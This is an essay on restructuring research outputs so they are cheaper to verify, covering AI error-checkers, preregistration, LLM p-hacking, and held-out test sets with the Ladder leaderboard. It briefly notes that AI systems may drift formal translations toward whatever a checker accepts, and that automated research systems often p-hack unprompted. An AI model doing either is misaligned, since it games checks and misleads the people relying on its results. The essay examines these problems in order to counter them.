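# Restructuring research outputs so that they are cheap to check

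## Why a research result can cost more to check than to produce

Checking a research result means deciding whether its author's claims hold up. This takes people's time and sometimes computation, and the amount depends on the result's form as well as its subject. A theorem with a forty-page proof in prose takes a reader much more work to check than the same theorem with a proof that a computer can verify line by line. Restructuring a research output means changing its form so that checking it takes less work. An author might file the analysis plan before collecting data, publish the code behind each figure, or have someone else hold the test data.

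AI systems have made this problem more pressing because they now write papers, proofs and analyses at little cost, while the people who check them read no faster than before. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) notes that checking a dense proof line by line can take a reviewer days. It also reports that total submissions to three large AI conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) rose from 17,051 in 2020 to 45,354 in 2025 and about 73,900 in 2026, though the 2026 total includes an estimate for one conference. The paper does not claim that AI accounts for all of the rise, but early measurements cited in the review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) associate detected use of generative AI with 36 to 60% more preprints.

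### What the reader of a paper has to do

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, sets out the steps of checking an ordinary paper. Suppose its abstract claims that a new teaching method raises exam scores. The reader first has to pin down the claim, which may differ slightly between the abstract, the results and the conclusion. The reader then has to find the evidence, which could be in a table, an appendix or an earlier paper. The argument will also rest on unstated assumptions, such as that the two groups of pupils were equally able at the start, and the reader has to identify these. Only then can the reader test whether the evidence supports the claim, often by recomputing something. The reader also has to keep track of limitations throughout, since authors may concede a point in one paragraph and overlook it later.

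Much of the work of checking a paper is reconstructing its argument. According to Ma, an author has in mind something like a web of claims that depend on evidence and on one another, and writing flattens this web into a sequence of sentences that reads well. The author works out the structure once, but every referee, reader or AI system that checks the paper has to rebuild it, so saving a little work on each check adds up. Ma's remedy is to publish the web next to the paper.

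Ma separates three things that reviewers judge: validity (whether the evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning support the claims), novelty (whether the field already knew the result) and significance (whether the result matters, and to whom). An expert can often form a first opinion on novelty and significance from the abstract, one figure and knowledge of the field. Judging validity usually requires working through all the evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning. The form of the output also makes the most difference to this step, because a clearer layout cannot make a result new or important.

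Critics can object that the work of judging novelty and significance also grows with the number of submissions, and that the only real test of validity is to redo the research. Ma accepts much of this and claims only that checking whether arguments are valid is a large and neglected part of the work. This concession matters most in experimental fields, where readers cannot tell from the text, however it is arranged, whether the instruments were accurate.

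### The filter that production cost used to provide

Ma argues that the effort required to produce a paper used to screen out some unserious work. A plausible paper took expertise, data and months of revision, and most people who put in that much were serious. Peer review, citation and journal prestige filtered what remained. Once a plausible paper takes almost no effort to produce, those filters lose the benefit of that earlier screening. They work only as long as the time needed to check one paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within the hours that researchers can spare.

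Ma argues from incentives and does not measure how well the old filter worked, but it certainly let mistakes through. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran an error checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5 over 2,500 papers that had already passed review at ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. It flagged an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper. The researchers checked 316 of the flags by hand and confirmed 263, most of them minor. The average for NeurIPS rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, which is consistent with Ma's argument, but longer papers and hastier authors could also explain the rise.

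### How many errors AI systems find

Current AI systems appear unable to read prose papers and reliably find the errors in them. If they could, there would be little reason to change the form of research outputs. *The Verification Bottleneck*, a 2026 contribution to ICLR, states in its abstract that current AI has a recall of only 21% on errors in manuscripts. This figure is widely repeated, but the abstract does not name the test that produced it. Recall is the share of the known errors that a system finds, and precision is the share of the system's flags that point to real errors.

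*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers from ten fields. The papers contain 91 errors, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction and acknowledged by the original authors. OpenAI's o3 (April 2025 version) did best of the ten models tested, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro followed with a recall of 10.1%, and several open models found almost none of the errors.

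The scoring counted a flag as correct only if it named the right location and described the same error as the annotation. All other flags counted as false, even those that identified real mistakes missing from the annotations. The average also combines very different detection rates. Given four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images, which made up 27 of the 91 errors.

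Newer systems do better, but it is hard to tell by how much. Jayaram and colleagues tested systems on 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them. The Paper Assistant Tool, which divides a paper into segments, uses more computation on the harder ones and merges the reports, found 89.7%. Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with the earlier 21.1%, but warn that their grader was more lenient. The 21.1% is also o3's recall over all types of error, including duplicated images, and o3 was already much better at finding equation errors.

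Other researchers plant errors in existing papers and count how many a system catches. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) does this in astrophysics and machine learning, *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) in eight subject classes from econometrics to genomics, and *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) in psychology. Bianchi and colleagues also tested their own checker this way. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) instead uses real mistakes, from papers that their authors had withdrawn.

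| Test | Errors to find | Best system | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 real errors, ten fields | o3 | 21.1% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real errors in equations and proofs | Paper Assistant Tool | 89.7% |
| Teo and colleagues | real errors in withdrawn papers | MLR, on Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.1% exact match, 26.1% loose match |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 planted, AI papers | GPT-5 checker | 60.0% |
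| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 planted, astrophysics | Skepthical | 70.6% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 planted, machine learning | GPT-5.5 with a long prompt | 81.1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | planted, eight subject classes | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% |
| Litvak | 100 planted, psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% |

The 21% figure is therefore out of date as a statement about AI in general, but no single number can replace it. Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. Teo and colleagues' system caught more than 70% of the contradictions they had planted in papers' main claims, but did far worse on the withdrawn papers. Vague retraction notes may explain part of that drop. The subject matter may explain another part, since the withdrawn papers were mostly theoretical mathematics and physics, and the system was designed with machine learning conferences in mind. Results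 also depend on the prompt and the model. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, recall ranged from 11.9% to 60.5%.

Even with high recall, somebody still has to read the flags. Litvak's best system wrote 512 comments on ten papers to catch 71 errors, and nobody knows how many of the other comments were right. Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms on clean copies, and for most systems fewer than 10% of flags were clearly false. Flags about mathematics were more often wrong. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Among authors who tried Google's tool before submitting to the theory conference STOC, 55.8% rated its feedback as mostly or entirely factual.

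Pooling results from several systems helps find errors. It raised Litvak's total from 71 to 93 and the recall of Nguyen and colleagues from 71.6% to 83.3%. Pooling helps much less with deciding whether a result is sound, because models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray reports a similar warning from the economist Christian Catalini and his co-authors, who call using AI to check AI a "tempting shortcut".

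The seven errors that every system in Litvak's test missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the authors' disclosures about preregistration and their statement that they had reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that these were missing. A better reader might have noticed the gap but could not have filled it. More capable models do not remove this limit on checking prose, because a paper with no record of what its authors planned or discarded contains nothing to check its reported results against.

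### Claims, artifacts and verdicts

Restructuring gives the checker something more definite than prose to work on, but it also creates a new way to go wrong. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes this problem with three terms. The claim is what the author asserts, in words, numbers, tables or figures. The artifact is the object that someone checks, such as a script, a log, a test submission, a registered plan or a formal statement. The verdict is the result of checking the artifact, such as "tests passed", "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05".

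Checking a result means confirming both that the artifact, such as a script or formal proof, matches the claim and that the verdict on the artifact is correct. A good tool can handle the second part. If a sound proof checker accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, and if a tested statistics package returns an estimate, that is the estimate for the data and model it was given. No tool ensures that the artifact matches the claim. Suppose a paper claims that a drug lowers blood pressure in adults, but the script behind the claim drops every patient over 65. The script runs and the p-value is correct, but only for patients aged 65 or under. Similarly, a program can confirm an algebraic identity for a = 2 and b = 3 when the paper asserts it for all numbers. A proof in Lean, a language whose small core program checks every step, can also establish a slightly different theorem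 from the one in the text.

Fidelity is whether the artifact matches the claim in meaning. Eigner and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Statement fidelity, the weaker kind, requires the same objects, hypotheses and conclusion, including the quantitative details. In statistics, these details include the population, the test and any correction for multiple comparisons. Argument fidelity, the stronger kind, also requires the artifact to follow the author's own argument. Statement fidelity is enough for checking whether a theorem is true, but an author who wants to know whether the proof works as written also needs argument fidelity.

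AI systems make artifacts easier to produce, but they can also widen the gap between the claim and the artifact. A system that keeps revising its translation of a claim until the tool accepts it has an incentive to drift towards whatever is easiest to prove. A second AI system can look for this drift, but it will miss the error if it misreads the claim in the same way. Some claims are also ambiguous, and only the person responsible for them can decide what was meant. If a paper gives the largest value as 0.37, for example, that could be the exact value or a rounded one, and a check could succeed on one reading and fail on the other.

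### When restructuring pays

Restructuring therefore exchanges one long job, reading and reconstructing, for two shorter ones, running the check and confirming fidelity, and somebody has to build the artifact first. Let R be the one-time cost of restructuring, m the number of people who will check the result, c the cost of one check in the old form, c′ the cost in the new form and f the cost of checking fidelity. The exchange saves work overall when

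R + m(c′ + f) < m·c.

Suppose, for illustration, that R = 10 hours, m = 5 checkers, c = 8 hours, c′ = 1 hour and f = 2 hours. The left side, R + m(c′ + f), is then 10 + 5 × 3 = 25 hours, and the right side, mc, is 40 hours. Restructuring saves each checker 5 hours, so two checkers recover the 10 hours it took, and each additional checker saves another 5. If only one person will ever check the result, restructuring is not worthwhile, because it raises the total from 8 hours to 13.

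If an AI system writes the script or the formal statement, R falls towards zero. The total drops from 25 hours to 15, and the condition becomes c′ + f < c, which no longer depends on m. Restructuring then saves time even with a single checker, taking 3 hours instead of 8. This could revive interest in structured publication. Ma notes that earlier schemes stalled largely because authors had to do the extra work and saw no return.

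A large f removes the saving. With f at 7 hours, each checker spends 8 hours, the same as before, so R is never recovered, however many checkers there are. With f at 9 hours, the total is 60 hours, compared with 40 without the artifact, and it would still be 50 if the artifact took no time to make. Reducing R may also increase f. An author who writes a script by hand knows fairly well what it does, but an author who gets one from an AI system has to find out, so some of the time saved in R may be added to f. Checking fidelity once, in public, can limit this problem because later readers can rely on the audit. With f at 2 hours and checkers who trust the audit, the illustrative total falls to 10 + 2 + 5 × 1 = 17 hours.

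If better AI reviewers cut the time needed to check prose from 8 hours to 3 without missing more errors, restructuring no longer saves time overall at the original R and f. The inequality also assumes that the old and new methods check the same claims, but an artifact often covers only some of a paper's claims.

Six techniques aim to make c′ much smaller than c, and each takes a different part of the work off the reader.

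- Preregistration puts the hypotheses and the analysis plan on public record before anyone sees the data, so the reader need not guess whether the authors chose the analysis after looking at the results.
- A held-out test set stays out of reach of the people and systems whose work it scores, which removes most of the labor of finding out whether they had already seen the answers.
- A standardized evaluation harness is shared software that fixes how a system runs and how its answers score, and it saves the reader from reconstructing each developer's private set-up before comparing two numbers.
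- An executable paper carries the data and code that generate its results, so the reader can rerun the analysis instead of rebuilding it from the methods section.
- A provenance log links each reported result to the data, code and steps that produced it, and so replaces the hunt for the evidence.
- A machine-checkable specification states in a formal language what must hold, which lets a program take over the step-by-step checking of the proof and leaves the reader to judge whether the statement is the right one.

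## Registered Reports and the preregistration of experiments

Preregistration supplies part of the record that ordinary papers lack. Before collecting data, researchers deposit a plan with a registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted, which dates it and prevents further edits. The plan sets out their hypotheses, sample size, statistical tests and rules for excluding participants. Readers can later compare it with the paper.

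### Why the number of analyses matters

Many experimental papers use p-values as evidence for their findings. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect, and by convention researchers call a result statistically significant when p < 0.05. A single test of an effect that does not exist will therefore be significant about 5% of the time. With 20 independent tests of effects that do not exist, the chance that none is significant is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%. If researchers report only a significant test and leave out the other 19, the reader cannot tell that its p-value is very weak evidence of a real effect.

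A reader who knew about all 20 tests could correct for them by requiring p < 0.05/20 = 0.0025 from each, which brings the chance of any false positive back to just under 5%. But the reader would need to know what the analyses were as well as how many the authors ran, because analyses of the same data tend to overlap, and 20 overlapping analyses are usually less likely to produce any false positives than 20 independent tests.

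Researchers call this kind of searching p-hacking. A related practice, HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known), means presenting a hypothesis suggested by the data as if it had come first. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes the case of Brian Wansink's Food and Brand Lab at Cornell, which reported that larger plates make people overeat and that cartoon stickers get children to eat more apples. Investigators found that the lab had often sliced and reanalyzed its data until significant effects appeared, and journals retracted 18 of its papers. Researchers can also p-hack unintentionally, by making each choice in good faith but after seeing the results.

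Readers can compare the registered plan with the paper to check whether the reported test is the one the researchers planned. A match does not show that the effect is real, because even a single planned test has a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect.

### The two stages of a Registered Report

A journal can still reject a preregistered study because its results are dull. Registered Reports, which the journal Cortex began to accept in 2013, address this by splitting peer review into two stages.

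At Stage 1 the authors submit the introduction, methods and analysis plan before collecting data. Reviewers judge the question and the design, and can still ask for a larger sample or a better control group. If the plan satisfies them, the journal gives an in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the plan. The authors then register the plan and run the study. At Stage 2 they submit the complete paper, and reviewers check whether the authors kept to the plan, explained any departures and drew conclusions that fit the evidence. Reviewers may not reopen the debate over the hypotheses or methods. Authors can add unplanned analyses if they label them as exploratory.

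In this format, referees do much of their work before the study begins, when their criticism can still improve it. The format also removes most of the motive for p-hacking, since null results (those that show no significant effect) get published too. But authors usually wait several months for Stage 1 review before they can begin, which is hard on anyone with a short contract or an expiring grant.

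### Fewer positive results in Registered Reports

If selective reporting inflates the number of confirmed hypotheses in ordinary papers, Registered Reports should confirm fewer. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the 71 Registered Reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary hypothesis-testing studies. The results supported the article's first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary studies.

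A figure of 96% is hard to explain without some selection. The share of positive results depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are true and on statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect that exists:

share positive = (share true × power) + (share false × 0.05).

At 80% power, a common target, researchers who tested only true hypotheses would get positive results 80% of the time. Honestly reaching the 96% seen in ordinary articles would take near-perfect power and almost no false hypotheses. The 44% in Registered Reports is what we would expect at 80% power if about 52% of the hypotheses were true. Counting partial support as support could explain some of the excess in ordinary articles, but probably not all of it.

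It is much harder to say how much of the 52-point gap comes from the format. Researchers who are guaranteed publication may be more willing to test riskier hypotheses or repeat a famous experiment they suspect is wrong, and either choice would lower the share of positive results without any change in bias. Researchers who choose Registered Reports may also be more careful than average whatever format they use. Separating these explanations would require randomly assigning similar studies to the two formats, which Scheel and colleagues did not do. They suggest only that reduced bias is a plausible factor.

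Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, made a similar comparison in sport and exercise science, and matched articles by journal and year. They compared 41 hypotheses from ten Registered Reports with 162 from 59 traditional articles. Across all hypotheses, 54% were supported in the Registered Reports and 79% in the traditional articles, a significant difference (p < .001). For first hypotheses alone, the measure Scheel and colleagues used, the rates were 70% and 86%, and the difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = .095). The direction agrees with the psychology result, but the 41 hypotheses come from only ten papers. Hypotheses within a paper share participants and methods, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number from separate papers would. Matching by journal and year does not control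 for authors' choice of question either.

The evidence for preregistration without a Stage 1 review is weaker. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites smaller effects and more null results among preregistered studies as early signs that the reform works. Pick, Takola and colleagues, in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, note that studies with this finding had pooled ordinary preregistrations with Registered Reports. They identify only one study that examined ordinary preregistration separately, and it found no clear reduction in bias. That study compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. The shares of positive results were 69% for the preregistered studies and 68% for the others (Pick and colleagues mislabel these as null results). Average effect sizes were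 0.29 and 0.36 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

The preregistered studies in that comparison had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and 55% of them based the sample size on a power calculation, compared with 23% of the others. The counting method may partly explain why the shares of positive results were similar. For the preregistered studies, the coders matched results to the hypotheses in the plan, while for the others they counted nearly every result in the results section, including many that the authors may never have cared about.

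### How closely papers follow their plans

Preregistration can limit p-hacking only if authors follow their plans or say where they departed from them. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined the articles that received a preregistration badge in *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. They compared 27 studies with their preregistered plans on six points, including sample size, exclusion criteria and statistical analysis. Two studies followed the plan completely, and in one the authors disclosed every deviation. The other 24 each had at least one deviation that the authors did not fully disclose, most often in the analysis (13 studies) or the exclusion criteria (12).

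Many deviations are harmless or sensible. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited an 81st by mistake and reported it. If the data violate an assumption of the planned test, sticking to the plan would be worse than changing it. But a reader who sees the badge and does not open the plan will assume that everything went as registered.

Claesen and colleagues also describe how much work it took to compare the plans with the papers. They set aside four of the 38 plans behind the badges because they could not tell which document was final, and seven more because the plan lacked basic details such as the sample size or the statistical analysis. Two raters assessed the remaining plans independently and then settled their disagreements. Authors had changed their wording between plan and paper, so the raters had to work out whether "racial prejudice" and "racial bias" were the same variable.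 When a plan was too vague to contradict, the raters gave its authors the benefit of the doubt. Comments from the original authors still led to some corrections.

Later studies in other fields found similar problems. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four manuscripts, 28% of the sample, either followed the plan or disclosed all their deviations. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, Peter Clayson's team looked for every preregistered study and Registered Report that used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. They found 385, of which 92 had led to published papers. Only 15 of these papers fully followed their plans. Clayson suggests that busy researchers neglect to report small changes and does not suspect fraud. Some of the other 293 studies may still be under way, but without a registry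 nobody could count the ones that researchers had quietly dropped.

Preregistration appears to work better when the plan is specific. Pick and colleagues cite a study of 15,992 test statistics by Brodeur and his co-authors, who found that preregistered studies avoided p-hacking only when they included a detailed analysis plan, and in particular a power analysis. A detailed plan is also quicker to compare with the paper, since the reader does not have to interpret it.

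Comparing the plan with the paper is mostly a fidelity cost, f, in the cost inequality, and these studies suggest that this cost is large enough for many readers to skip the comparison. *RegCheck* (2026) describes an open-source tool that uses a language model to compare registrations with papers point by point. Its developers built it because readers so often don't check registrations, but they are still evaluating it. Even if the tool listed differences reliably, someone would still have to decide which ones matter.

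### 2,430 versions of one experiment

Many researchers now run behavioral experiments on large language models (LLMs), for example by having a model play an economic game. Others use LLMs to label data for a statistical test. Both kinds of study involve choices that experiments on people do not, such as which model to use, the exact wording of the prompt, how random to make the answers, and what to do when the model refuses to answer. Testing another combination takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas recruiting another group of people takes far more time and money. Trying many combinations and reporting only the ones that worked is called a specification search, and the finished paper may show no sign of it.

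Vaccaro used anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen, to show the scale of the problem. She combined nine models from three families with three standing instructions to the model, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of introducing the anchor, five questions and two rules for handling outliers. This gives 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions of the experiment. She calculated for each version an anchoring index, on which zero means no effect and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

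The results ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could therefore choose versions that show human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring. The researcher could even report consistent anchoring across three models from different families, which sounds like a robustness check but could be a selection from a much larger set of disagreeing results.

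Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether LLMs show anchoring. Some of the spread between versions of the experiment may also be real, since models could respond more strongly to an anchor in a direct question than to one mentioned in passing. In that case, preregistering a single version would prevent cherry-picking but answer only a narrow question. Vaccaro proposes preregistering a whole set of versions and the rule for combining them, then reporting every result.

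Her template for such experiments asks for the following:

- the exact model version and settings, including limits on the length of answers and the number of retries
- every prompt word for word, because small changes in wording can change the results
- the history of pilot testing, including how many prompts and models the researcher tried
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the treatment of refusals and malformed answers
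- the full list of models or prompts for any robustness check, with a commitment to report them all
- a statement that data collection has not begun, and a plan for sharing the code and the models' raw answers.

Researchers who need to adjust the design as they go can register the rules for doing so. For instance, they might commit to using harder questions if a model gets more than 90% right in the pilot.

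Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and his co-authors, who doubt the benefit of preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that the low cost makes it easy to search through many versions of an experiment, and that preregistration restores some of the friction that expense used to provide. Rerunning published code shows whether the reported version gives the reported result, but not whether the author tried 50 others first. Some researchers nevertheless argue that publishing the code is enough, because anyone can rerun an AI experiment cheaply.

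### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

In a study of people, the time stamp on a preregistration is good evidence that the plan came before the data, because researchers cannot easily have the data before they recruit anyone. With an LLM that is already on the market, they can generate the data privately at any time. Someone could try 50 prompts on Monday, register the most favorable one on Tuesday and run the "official" experiment on Wednesday. The dates would be in the right order and the paper would match the plan. Vaccaro asks researchers to disclose such trials in her template, but she acknowledges that a dishonest researcher can lie.

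Thomas and colleagues propose a protocol that makes this kind of search much less useful. The researcher develops the procedure on current models and registers it along with a list of eligible future models. The researcher then runs the confirmatory analysis on the first eligible model released after registration. Since nobody outside the developer can normally query that model before its release, the researcher cannot tune the prompt to it. The protocol relies on the observation that a prompt that pushes one model towards the desired answer often fails to push the next one.

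The registration has to define eligibility precisely enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies. It might list the model families, set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, and include a rule for entirely new families. It also has to specify when to discard a model for giving too many unusable answers, because otherwise the researcher could reject a model whose results were inconvenient and wait for another.

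#### Testing the protocol

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with a known true answer. In one, a model classified each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. They assumed people had written all of them, since the reviews predate widely available LLMs. In the other, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. No treatment took place between the two days, so the second day should have had fewer calories about half the time.

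The researchers ran 11 configurations, which differed in prompt, settings or the number of items per request, on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. They then checked whether a successful configuration also worked on the next model to come out.

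In the review task, 17 of 23 hacks (73.9%) failed on the next model, and in the dietary task 32 of 44 did (72.7%). For example, Claude Opus 4.5 labeled 3 to 6% of the reviews as AI-written when it received them in batches of ten, but the next model, GPT 5.2, labeled none as AI-written.

Most of these comparisons used models that already existed. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment on March 25, 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, was released six days later. Seven configurations had hacked the previous model, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, a 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from roughly 49% to 97%.

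A researcher who tries to beat the protocol does slightly better. Registering the configuration with the most extreme result on the current model, or the one that had worked on the most models so far, failed at least 60% of the time. Restricting the list to one company's models lowered the protection to as little as 50%, though this figure comes from few cases. The protocol did not seem to hide real effects. When the researchers resampled the diaries to create true differences of various sizes, these differences replicated on the next model about as often as in a repeat run on the original.

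#### How much protection it gives

The threshold in the dietary task is low, because a model guessing at random would meet it about 31% of the time by choosing the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. A conventional one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%, which only two of the 44 hacks reached. Thomas and colleagues chose the lower threshold to detect small shifts, and they report that the protocol still works well at most other thresholds.

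Their published results can also be compared with chance. In the dietary task, 44 of 184 valid combinations of model and configuration (24%) crossed the threshold. A configuration that had crossed it on one model did so again on the next in 12 of 44 cases (27%). A successful hack on one model was therefore hardly more likely to work on the next than an arbitrary configuration. This supports the protocol, since p-hacking often consists of exploiting lucky fluctuations, but it is weak evidence about prompts that bias models strongly. In the review task, 12% of all combinations crossed the threshold but 26% of the hacks carried over, so some of the bias did pass from one model to the next.

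The protocol also fails if a researcher secretly registers several plans and publishes only the one that works. If each hack had an independent 27% chance of surviving, five registrations would give a 79% chance that at least one did. Registries offer some protection. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions, and OSF makes registrations public after an embargo. A developer's staff and early testers may have access to a model before its release, so the release date does not prove that they had no data before then.

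Waiting for a new model without registering a plan would not be enough, because the researcher could search again once it arrived. Four of the six models released after the preregistration still had at least one configuration that produced a false result. Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of only about ten days for the next eligible model.

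Thomas and colleagues tested only two tasks, each with two possible answers, and they do not know whether the results extend to open-ended text or other kinds of analysis. The protocol also suits studies that use an LLM as an instrument better than studies of a particular LLM, because testing GPT 5.5's successor would not show whether GPT 5.5 itself shows anchoring. The protocol would suit automated research systems, which run many such analyses and, according to earlier studies that Thomas and colleagues cite, often p-hack without anyone telling them to. The software could require a registered plan before running a confirmatory analysis.

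### Research that a plan does not cover

Preregistration applies to studies that test a prediction against data the researchers have not yet seen, but much research does not do this. A biologist who sequences the microbes in a cave may have no hypothesis until the results arrive, and could plan little in advance beyond how to collect the samples. Vaccaro asks only that researchers label such work as exploratory and test any surprising finding in a separate preregistered study. Readers can use the label to judge how cautious to be, but it does not help them check the finding.

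Theoretical work gains almost nothing from a time-stamped plan, because a proof is equally valid whether or not its author predicted the theorem. People who build software, instruments or data sets usually revise their goals as they learn what works, so a fixed plan would soon be out of date. Others can judge such a tool by using it, or by scoring it on test data that its builders have never seen.

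Even where preregistration fits, most researchers do not use it. According to surveys that Pick and colleagues cite, between 7% and 16% of psychology articles from 2022 were preregistered, and an informal count put the 2023 share in ecology and evolutionary biology below 1%.

A plan may also specify a sample that is too small, a misleading measure or a hypothesis that nobody doubted. It fixes one analysis among several defensible ones, and finding out whether the others give the same result takes reanalysis, ideally by independent teams. Stage 1 reviewers can catch some of these faults, and Pick and colleagues cite a study in which researchers rated Registered Reports as more rigorous than ordinary articles. But catching them takes careful reading by experts, the kind of work that restructuring is supposed to reduce. For example, a team might register a plan to measure a diet's success by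 having an LLM estimate calories from food diaries. If the LLM estimates calories badly, the result will be wrong even if the team follows the plan exactly.

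## Test sets that someone else holds

A registered plan does not suit some research, such as predictive methods that their builders keep revising, but an outsider can still measure how well the final version works on new cases.

Suppose a team claims that its program can recognize skin cancer in new photographs. To check this from the paper, a reader would need to know where the photographs came from, whether any were used in both training and testing, and how many versions of the program the team tried. If an outside organizer holds the test set, the organizer collects new photographs with known diagnoses, keeps the diagnoses private, and counts how many the program gets right. Readers can then judge the claim by a single score that the team had no part in computing.

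Building and guarding the set takes work (R in the cost inequality), but one set can score thousands of submissions with almost no extra work for each one. The reader still has to judge whether the test items resemble the cases the claim covers. A program that does well on photographs from one hospital's cameras may do worse on photographs from a phone.

### How far off a score can be

A score on 1,000 items only estimates the score on the whole population that the items came from. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard bound on the error. Suppose the organizer draws n test items independently from the population, and competitors fix their k submissions without any knowledge of the test labels. For one submission, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of an error larger than ε at 2exp(−2ε²n) or less. Adding up the chances for k submissions gives at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n).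 Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the k scores is within ε of its true value.

With n = 1,000 test items and δ = 0.05, the margin for a single submission is √(ln(2/0.05)/2,000), or about 0.043, so a score of 80% means a true accuracy between roughly 76% and 84%. For 10,000 submissions, the margin is √(ln(20,000/0.05)/2,000), or about 0.080, which is less than double. About 3,500 test items would bring it back to 0.043.

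This is the same kind of correction as dividing 0.05 by the number of tests. The organizer can apply it more reliably than a reader of an ordinary paper can, because every submission passes through the organizer's server, so nobody has to trust the authors' count.

### How feedback breaks the bound

The bound no longer applies once competitors use their scores to design the next submission, because later submissions carry information about the hidden labels. Researchers call the result adaptive overfitting, where scores rise on this test set but not on new cases.

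Blum and Hardt describe an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, for example, the attacker could submit 1,000 sets of random answers and keep those that score 50% or better, which is about half. On average, each kept set agrees with the hidden answers on about 51.3% of the questions. The attacker then answers each question with the majority vote of the kept sets. The small advantages add up, and this last submission scores about 71%, although it would get only 50% on new questions. The error is about 21 points, while the bound for fixed submissions would have allowed about 7.

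An honest analyst can make a similar mistake. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst picked out attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, checked them against the holdout data, kept those that correlated there too, and built a classifier from the 500 strongest. The classifier's accuracy on the holdout data was over 63%, because the analyst had already used that data to choose the attributes.

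When a competitor sees the score of each submission before making the next, the bound has to cover every submission they might have made as well as the k that arrived. Each possible score can lead to a different next submission, so the number of possible submissions multiplies with each round. If the server reports scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle's did when Blum and Hardt wrote, there are soon far too many for the bound to be useful.

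### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, keeps the tree small by telling competitors less. It works as follows:

1. The organizer chooses a step size η, such as 0.01.
2. When a submission arrives, the server computes its error rate on the hidden labels.
3. If the error rate beats the competitor's previous best by more than η, the server publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
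4. Otherwise the server shows the previous best again, and the competitor learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

Blum and Hardt's leaderboard publishes a new score only when a submission lowers the best published error rate by at least η. This can happen only about 1/η times before the error rate reaches zero, so most submissions don't change the published score. Blum and Hardt prove that, for k submissions and a test set of n examples, the best published score will, with high probability, differ from the true error rate of the best submission so far by at most the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the competitor uses the feedback. They also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(ln(k)/n).

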